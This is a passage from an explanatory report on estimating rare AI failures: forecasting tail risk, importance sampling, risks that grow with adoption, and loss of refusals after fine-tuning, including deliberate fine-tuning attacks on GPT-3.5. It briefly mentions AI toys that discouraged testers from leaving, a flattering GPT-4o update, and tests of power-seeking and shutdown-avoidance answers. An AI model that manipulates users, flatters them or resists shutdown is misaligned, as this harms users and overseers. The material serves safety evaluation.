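Simulation reduces the time and money each test takes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says enough testing is feasible for some systems if developers can automate the tests or trust the simulation. Butler and Finelli made a similar exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, it would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million years. Developers can similarly speed up testing of language models by running many copies at once. If a conversation cost one cent to run and grade, a large developer could afford the $1 million needed for 100 million conversations. Finding 100 million conversations that resemble future use would be harder.

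The remaining option is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe draft guidance for British nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need a lower risk have to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The clinic could have its pharmacy check every prescription against an allergy list that patients fill in themselves, so that an allergy missing from a note would not be enough to cause harm. The check would not work if the pharmacy copied its list from the app's notes.

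Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that doing so is practical in every case. He also worries that engineers who merely follow a standard, without estimating reliability where they can, will miss chances to reduce risk.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

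The rule of three treats all passed tests alike, though some may have come much closer to failure than others. A language model usually varies its reply to the same query, so a query that got a safe reply in a test may get a harmful one on the 500th attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict, in four steps, failures that no test has yet produced.

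1. **Measure each query's risk.** For every test query, the developer estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behavior.
2. **Take the ten riskiest queries.** Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from a few unusual queries, so the average query reveals little about it.
3. **Fit a line.** The developer converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For many kinds of data, extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line.
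4. **Extend the line.** The developer reads off how risky the worst query is likely to be among 10,000 or 100,000 queries.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 percent have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the single riskiest has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the riskiest in 100 queries to the riskiest in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the scores lie on a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries will shrink it by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or one in 60. A developer who saw no harmful replies in the test would therefore still have good reason to expect them when the system handles many more queries.

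The same line gives two other forecasts. One is how often queries will appear whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50 percent. The other is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers n different queries once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky, because many small risks add up.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. The predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72 percent of the time. The share rose to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to predict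 the worst of 90,000.

The method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The new method's forecasts were still off by an average factor of about 50, so some must have been very poor, though the large errors were mostly in estimates of tiny probabilities. Because the line depends on only ten queries, a different test set can change it considerably.

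In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence, which they could calculate without generating any replies. But a model can reveal the same information in many different words, so they also ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times, and they counted any reply that contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

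The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. The researchers gave a model standing instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

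These forecasts all assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from each refusal and new kinds of users both break this assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate by a factor of a million. They think this would work, but generating enough replies to check would be prohibitively expensive.

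### Making rare replies common enough to measure

A developer first needs good estimates of very small probabilities to extend the line. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain query once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who samples 500 replies will probably see no harmful ones. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how common such small probabilities are. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without wording designed to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they collected the one reply the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next word, and then 10,000 replies generated with the usual randomness.

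| Model | Harmful answer in one reply | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe after one reply but not after 10,000. However, another model graded the replies, and even rare false alarms can greatly inflate the 10,000-reply figure. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the tested model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for Olmo's replies.

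Generating 10,000 replies to every query takes too much computation for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, an older statistical method for estimating how often rare events occur. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small group and give each of them less weight in the final result.

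The weight of a reply x is the probability that the original model would write it, p(x), divided by the probability that the altered model would, q(x). With h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the estimate from k replies is

(1/k) × [h(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

Suppose half of 1,000 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to write each harmful one. Each harmful reply then counts as one ten-thousandth of a reply, and the estimated rate of harmful replies for the original model is 0.5/10,000, or one in 20,000.

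On average, the weights correct for the alteration exactly, as long as the altered model can write everything the original can. But a badly chosen alteration makes any single estimate unreliable. If the altered model mostly writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, nearly all the weights will be close to zero and a few large ones will determine the result. Angell and colleagues therefore search automatically for the altered model they expect to give the steadiest estimates.

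The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force to reach similar estimates. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, and helped most where these were rarest. The comparison is least certain for the smallest probabilities, because the brute-force figures came from only 10,000 replies, too few to estimate such probabilities reliably.

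Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. These small differences in wording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the most dangerous rewording. A low estimate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence about the topic as a whole.

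Estimates for many queries are more useful together. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of the rewritten requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70 percent, and the predictions were fairly accurate. They could count any harmful reply, while Jones and colleagues mostly had to look for one fixed sentence. But Angell and colleagues split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both groups, which would make prediction easier than for new requests.

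The method requires access to the model's weights, which the app developer does not have if it rents the model from another company. The model developer could apply the method to larger systems, but Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from small models that do not reason before they answer. They expect longer conversations to also require a simulated user.

The app developer can still look for near misses, for example by running 1,000 recorded visits through the app 100 times each and listing the ten in which it most often omits a patient's allergy. If the app keeps failing on the same visits, someone can listen to the recordings to find out why. Two people may have been talking at once, or the patient may have used an old brand name for a drug.

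## Planning for a system that succeeds beyond expectations

Suppose the clinic's app passes every test, and doctors like it so much that 2,000 other clinics subscribe within a year. The app is still the same, and the testers made no mistakes. But their results describe one clinic with 3,000 visits a month, and much of what happens at the others lies outside them. Success can undermine a sound test in five ways:

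- More use raises exposure, the number of occasions on which a system could fail. An error in one note in a million would occur about once in 28 years at the first clinic, but about six times a month across 2,000 clinics of the same size.
- Different users bring different risks. At a children's clinic, a parent often speaks for the patient.
- People find new purposes for the product. Doctors might start using the notes to justify insurance claims.
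- Many people act on the same output at once. If the app suggests a particular specialist for a common symptom, one referral does no harm, but hundreds in a week fill the specialist's waiting list.
- The model proves more capable than its tests suggested, for instance because someone gives it better tools or more computing time.

### Impacts "bigger than expected"

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify society-wide harms from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together and whether they intended the harm. One of their six types covers harm from technology whose impact is much larger than its makers expected. In one of two invented stories illustrating this type, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to develop a moderation filter, and the text leaks onto the internet, where people reuse it as insults.

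The other story is about a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it. The makers then release a free offline version, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from their sources of stress. Ordinarily they would soon forget about leaving a job or dropping out of college, but now they find that their friends are considering it too. Whole groups leave together, and unemployment rises. The trial had not recruited groups of friends, so it would have missed this even if the testers had graded the bot's answers perfectly.

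Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, when more copies of it are running. A bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in New York's Central Park gives that person a relaxing walk, but if a million copies do the same, the park is overcrowded. To adjust for this, each copy would need a rough count of the others. The stress bot could not have one, because nobody can count copies that run offline. A company that runs a bot on its own servers can count the sessions and have the bot vary its suggestions as the number rises.

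Critch and Russell also propose putting some features of society, such as the unemployment rate, outside a system's permitted influence. The system could predict its own effects and avoid large ones, or learn from a measurement from a trusted outside source. For the clinic's app, that measurement might be how long specialists take to read a note. In 2023 they called such methods preliminary and said nobody had applied them to language systems.

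The stories show how a harm could arise but are not evidence that it does. All five changes have documented cases, but few of those cases include proof of harm.

### More use and different users

OpenAI's staff underestimated ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022. Willison (2023) quotes an account in *The Atlantic* of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for the number of users in the first week was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and more than a billion people now use it, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users also sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. A forecast that multiplies the expected number of users by the messages each one sends in a short trial will therefore be too low.

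The users have changed as well. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that typically feminine names made up 37 percent of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52 percent in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English. None of these changes is harmful in itself, but tests based on early users' messages now represent current users less well.

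There is less evidence about harm to new groups of users. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization, reported that Kumma, a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, explained how to find and light matches and discussed sex in depth when researchers prompted it. OpenAI suspended the toymaker, FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that two of the toys it tested sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. These are researchers' tests, not reports of injured children, but they show how a downstream developer can put a chatbot in front of small children, for whom an answer that is usually appropriate for an adult, such as how to light a match, is dangerous.

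A group that is too small to matter in a trial can also be very large after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among the 700 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2025, the first group would be about 490,000 people and the second just over a million. A trial with 1,000 users would include about two such people on average.

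### The arithmetic of a changed population

Imagine a trial of a support chatbot with 100,000 sessions. Members of a vulnerable group account for 0.1 percent of the sessions, and the bot fails them once in 1,000 sessions. It fails everyone else once in a million. The expected number of failures in the trial is

100 × 1/1,000 + 99,900 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.2

The chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, so the trial will probably end with a perfect record. The bot then becomes popular and handles a billion sessions. The vulnerable group's share rises to 5 percent, perhaps because members recommend it to one another. The expected number of failures is now

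50,000,000 × 1/1,000 + 950,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 51,000

Changing one factor at a time separates the two effects:

| Expected failures | 0.1% of sessions from the vulnerable group | 5% from the vulnerable group |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 sessions | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion sessions | 2,000 | 51,000 |

The larger volume multiplies failures by 10,000, and the change in users multiplies them by roughly another 25. Volume has the larger effect, but a developer who knows the failure rate can plan for it, because only the change in users raises that rate. The total would also be well above the upper bound of about 30,000 failures that the rule of three gives after 100,000 sessions without a failure, because the mix of users has changed since the trial.

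Testing the vulnerable group separately would have revealed the problem with far fewer sessions. In 3,000 sessions with that group, the developer would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A trial with the original mix of users would have needed 3 million sessions to include that many from the group.

OpenAI does something similar for mental health emergencies, which are too rare for it to rely on ordinary conversations alone. It scored models on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to bring out bad responses. An updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines in 92 percent of them, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. OpenAI warns that these error rates, like those from red teaming, do not represent ordinary use. A developer still needs each group's failure rate in typical sessions to predict the number of failures.

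### New purposes

Anthropic made Claude Code for programmers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* quotes the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny as saying that people then used it to research vacations, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive and control an oven. A coding benchmark is a poor guide to whether an agent will cancel the right subscription. Anthropic responded with Cowork, a version that does not require the command line. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* reports that software development makes up only a small share of its use. Building a separate product for an unplanned use at least gives the developer a clear set of tasks to test.

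What people use a system for can also change gradually. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which analyzes conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that Brazilian use was split almost evenly between work and other purposes in early 2023, but the non-work share later rose to about 80 percent. In the other three countries, the split has barely changed since mid-2024, so data from one market may not predict a change in another.

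A four-week trial would also miss many of the ways people later use a system. After six months, ChatGPT users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days, although OpenAI counted every kind a person had ever tried, so the number could only rise. After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that requests for deeply personal advice, for example, had become much more common within about a year.

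### Many people acting at once

Suppose 1,000 doctors each misjudge 1 percent of cases, independently of one another. If they all saw the same case, about ten would typically get it wrong, and more than 30 almost never would. Now suppose they all follow an app that also misjudges 1 percent of cases. All 1,000 would then be wrong about one case in 100 and right about the rest. The average is still ten wrong doctors per case, so a test of average accuracy cannot distinguish the two situations, even though a hospital that can handle ten needless referrals may not be able to handle 1,000.

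The best documented example of people relying on the same AI product at once comes from the stock market. If trading falls whenever ChatGPT stops working, some investors were probably using it to trade. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) found that individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages, after controlling for factors such as a stock's price and recent returns. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also used outages and concluded that a significant number of investors let ChatGPT influence their decisions.

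A drop in trading does not show that investors received the same advice or that anyone lost money. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made stock prices more informative in the long run. Professor Wu, quoted by CUHK Business School, thinks chatbots echo existing market sentiment and do not independently influence trading. But Wu adds that users who trust the answers may act on them together and push up a price.

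AI agents can also influence one another, an effect that testing each agent alone would miss. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares the recommendations that language models make alone with those they make after seeing what other agents currently recommend. Seeing the others' choices changed the distribution of recommendations about nine times as much as seeing download counts had changed people's choices in an earlier music experiment. When the influence was stronger, as when the music site listed songs by popularity, the models' shift was about four times the human one. The tasks differed, so these comparisons are rough. Models that reason before answering generally herded less than those that do not.

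### A model that can do more than its tests suggested

A popular model attracts people who will spend more effort on it than its testers did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much difference this makes by varying the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, allowed for each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the study's leading models, released by April 2026, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so tests with a low limit miss successes on the hardest tasks first.

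*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers seven benchmarks in fields including software, mathematics and medicine. The team gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved. Repeated submissions improved scores on every benchmark where the team studied them. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so tests with a fixed budget may underestimate models more as the models improve. The team deliberately used simple methods, so determined users might get more out of the same models.

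More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The maker of a programming agent therefore has more reason to worry about hidden abilities than the clinic's app developer does.

Better software around a model can also improve its results. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), one of Anthropic's Opus models scored 56 percent on a set of tasks with one software framework and 84 percent with another.

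Changing how people work with the model can have a similar effect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed cases little better than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone did much better than both. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their views. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. The same kind of change in how people use a model could make a dangerous ability more useful.

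Developers also improve models without renaming them. AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had finished before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Setting limits and triggers

The app developer should first state the use for which its tests are valid. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends limiting claims about deployment to what the evidence supports. The developer's claim about allergies already specifies the kind of visit, but it also needs a limit on scale, such as 50 clinics and 150,000 notes a month.

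Next, the developer tests for ten and a hundred times the forecast use, which does not require a hundred times as many sessions. If the forecast implies five serious errors a week, the developer can ask whether its staff could investigate 50 or 500 a week. It can give specialists a full day of app-written notes and see what they overlook, or run many copies of the system on similar cases and count how often they make the same suggestion. For tests of dangerous abilities, it can raise the token limit tenfold and a hundredfold.

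Trials should also recruit connected groups. A trial of a chatbot like the one in Critch and Russell's story would give it to everyone in some groups of friends and to only one person in others. Comparing users across the two kinds of group shows whether people behave differently when their friends have the chatbot too. For the clinic, the group is a whole practice and the specialists who receive its notes.

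Such trials need more people, because members of a group resemble one another. With n people in groups of m and a correlation ρ between members' outcomes, the trial gives about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

unconnected people. If 300 people take part in groups of ten and the correlation is 0.1, the trial is worth about 158 independent participants.

Finally, the developer sets figures that trigger retesting:

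| Change | What to measure | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| More use | Notes per month | 75,000, half the tested limit |
| Different users | Share of visits with children or an interpreter | 1% |
| New purposes | Share of notes sent anywhere but the patient's file | 2% |
| Many acting at once | Share of a specialist's referrals that follow the app's suggestion | 20% |
| Greater capability | Model version, tools and token limits | Any increase or update |

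Some triggers can come from a calculation. If the support chatbot fails a vulnerable group at rate a and everyone else at rate b, the overall rate reaches a limit r when the group's share of sessions is

(r − b) / (a − b)

With the rates in the example and a limit of ten failures per million sessions, that share is about 0.9 percent. The developer would want to retest well before the share reaches that level.

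The faster use of a system grows, the earlier retesting should start. If use doubles every month and retesting takes two months, use will quadruple before the results arrive. Retesting should then start by the time use reaches a quarter of the tested limit.

Measuring a small group is also harder than counting sessions, because false alarms distort the count. Suppose 0.07 percent of users belong to the group, and a classifier detects 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. If the group's true share doubles, the flagged share will rise by only about 36 percent, so a trigger set to fire when the flagged share doubles will fire much too late.

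### Unpredictable adoption and the cost of testing

One objection is that nobody can forecast adoption well enough to plan these tests. If OpenAI's staff were wrong by at least a factor of ten about a single week, a small app company will hardly do better over two years. Testing for every possible success would also waste money, since most products never become popular. AISI points out that reliable estimates need many tasks and several repeats of each, which makes tests with large token budgets especially expensive.

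Triggers largely answer this objection because they depend on current use rather than a forecast. Most of the cost then falls on the makers of products that have grown, who can usually better afford it. Even when the forecast is poor, tests at ten and a hundred times the forecast show roughly how much use the system can handle. AISI is also trying to find the smallest token budget that makes each test informative, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

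Triggers work only if someone can measure use and act on the result in time. A product that gains a million users in five days will grow faster than its developer can retest it, unless the developer can limit access. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn how many copies are running. A company that supplies a model to a toymaker may see only requests for text, and not know that the users are children, unless the contract requires the toymaker to report who they are.

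## Retesting models that downstream developers have changed

The app developer fine-tuned the supplier's model on the two hospitals' notes, so the clinic's app runs on a version the supplier never tested. If the original refused 95 percent of harmful requests, the fine-tuned version may refuse as many or far fewer, and the developer can find out only by rerunning the test.

Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits: eight bits allow 256 different values, while two bits allow only four. Pruning deletes parameters that seem to contribute little. Some developers merge two models by averaging their parameters:

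merged parameter = (1 − λ) × (parameter in model A) + λ × (parameter in model B)

Here λ sets how much of model B goes into the average. Even if both suppliers tested their own models thoroughly, neither tested the averaged model.

Most of the evidence concerns fine-tuning, but some concerns compression. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which two-bit storage weakened a model's safety more than four-bit or eight-bit storage did. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites research showing that pruning can easily damage safety training.

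### Harmless data, weaker refusals

The concern goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model for one pass through ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

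| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 91.8 percent. But the increase from harmless data matters more to a well-meaning developer, because screening the training data for harmful content would not prevent it.

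Fraser and colleagues later found the same effect in two other small models and showed how much it varies by chance. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one run's model complied with 73 percent of harmful requests and another's with 82 percent. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to test it again, even if the data is the same.

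### Safety that falls and then recovers

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian research group, object in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that earlier studies chose their training settings almost arbitrarily, whereas a real developer picks the version of a model that does its job best. They fine-tuned four open-weight models, Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 billion and 8 billion, on five harmless datasets. These contained general instructions, school math problems, science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, and yes-or-no questions about a text.

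For each model and dataset, the team tried four settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. It saved the model after each of five passes through the data, for 400 versions in all. Each version answered 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources, and another model, Llama Guard, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and the Qwen 4-billion-parameter model, which had started much less safe than the others, had improved. Only the small Llama model was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the task was usually highest after the last pass, so developers would tend to release a version whose safety had already recovered. Qi and colleagues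 mostly tested after one pass, when safety may be near its lowest.

A developer shouldn't count on this recovery. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five passes, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know what caused the recovery in theirs. The next table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful for the most accurate version of each model.

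| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School math | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple choice | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes or no | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

### When a judge mistakes nonsense for harm

The two highest figures, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice questions, are misleading. Those models had learned to reply with a single letter, and they often did so even when someone asked for help with a crime. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter such as "B" gives no useful help.

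Vishnubhotla and colleagues noticed the problem by reading answers with a high perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to another language model, in this case the old GPT-2:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Incoherent text has a high perplexity. For the Qwen 4-billion model, versions with higher perplexity also tended to get worse safety ratings. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity in every safety test of a fine-tuned model. If a model answers everything with "B", training it to refuse more won't fix that.

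The choice of judge and prompts also changed the conclusions. A second judge, which recorded whether the model complied, generally gave higher rates than Llama Guard, because a model can answer a harmful request without saying anything dangerous. For the small Llama model trained on general instructions, the two judges' results often differed on whether safety had improved or worsened. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on math was safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

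A grader's errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if fine-tuning leaves the grader's error rates unchanged. In the earlier example of invented allergies, the flagged rate was 2.8 percent when the true rate was 1 percent. If the fine-tuned model's new style raised the grader's false-alarm rate from 2 to 6 percent, the flagged rate would rise to 6.7 percent, even though the model would be no more dangerous.

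### Models that people have published

Han and Takahashi tested fine-tuned models that others had shared on Hugging Face. They chose from about 2,700 models derived from four originals, favoring those with good documentation and including a variety of purposes and methods. Some were deliberately unsafe. Their results therefore cannot show what share of public models are less safe than the originals.

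The eight Llama models in the final comparison scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original. But one of them was the version from before Llama was trained as an assistant, and without it the average drop is about 3 points. The four Qwen models scored slightly higher on safety than their original but 20 points lower on accepting harmless requests. One of them gained 18 points on safety and lost 30 on accepting harmless requests, so a safety test alone would have made it look like a clear improvement.

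Medical models vary just as much. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models from six well-known families with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not significant.

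*SafeTune* (2026) describes the case most like the clinic's app, a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, but its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. A developer who checked only the medical score would have missed the drop in refusals.

*SafeTune* also provides some indirect evidence about merging, because one of its repairs adds a correction to the model's parameters. At a fifth of full strength, the correction raised refusals to 72 percent. In a separate run at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5 percent and the medical score fell to 20.7 percent. Anyone who mixes parameters from different models therefore needs to test the exact mixture.

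### Other languages

Retesting a changed model only in English can miss a loss of safety in other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined 357 versions of six small open-weight models. They chose models of this kind because people can easily adapt them and run them on their own devices. They trained the models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. One Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests hardly changed when they trained and tested it in English, but quadrupled when they did both in Portuguese. Changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in general ability.

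Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automated judge then flagged 17.9 percent of its Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2 percent, but detected no change in English. When the team left Korean out of the fine-tuning data, the Korean rate rose just as much.

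Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read samples of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Each found a real increase, but only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the one the judge found. One team member had found no clear increase in earlier samples. The judge also flagged answers to harmless Korean prompts 5.5 percentage points more often when they came from the fine-tuned model, which suggests that its ratings partly reflected a change in style.

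### Why harmless data might do this

Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something new. Fraser and colleagues tested this idea by training a Llama model on its own answers to the questions in two datasets. This did much less damage than training on answers written by people, so the cause seems to be the new material rather than the training procedure. The test can't distinguish new content from new style, though. Forgetting alone doesn't easily explain the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw, because further training should make a model forget more.

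Qi and colleagues also suggest that helpfulness conflicts with caution. Ordinary training examples reward answering and seldom show a refusal. When the researchers mixed 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose to 19.7 percent, compared with 31.8 percent without them. This fits a conflict, but the safety examples would also help a model that had merely forgotten its earlier safety training.

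*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports experiments in which models kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning when the supplier's safety data was less like the customer's data. This might help a supplier choose its safety data, but a customer who cannot see that data can't use the finding to predict how fine-tuning will affect refusals.

The most direct evidence comes from tracking a model's parameters during training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and recorded how its parameters changed. Moving the original model's parameters in that direction made it less safe. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 harmless examples, and its parameters drifted steadily in the same direction. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fastest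 drift but later dropped below 1, so a small drop early in training did not guarantee that the model would stay safe.

Nikkumbh and colleagues add support for this account. They gave Tiny Aya random parameter changes as large as those from fine-tuning and detected no increase in flagged answers, so the size of the change alone does not explain the damage. But neither experiment explains why harmless examples push a model in a dangerous direction.

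### Upstream choices that limit later ones

Upstream decisions can restrict a downstream developer even if fine-tuning can reverse them. Hopkins and colleagues studied this with image classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds. Water birds usually appear against water, so a classifier may rely on the background. The team treated the background as a sensitive attribute, like race or sex in a hiring system, and trained each upstream model to minimize

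prediction error + α × unfairness

A higher α gives fairness more weight. One measure of unfairness was the difference in how often the classifier gave a positive answer for each of the two backgrounds, and two others compared error rates. The team then fine-tuned the upstream models with various fairness goals, training more than 10,000 models in total.

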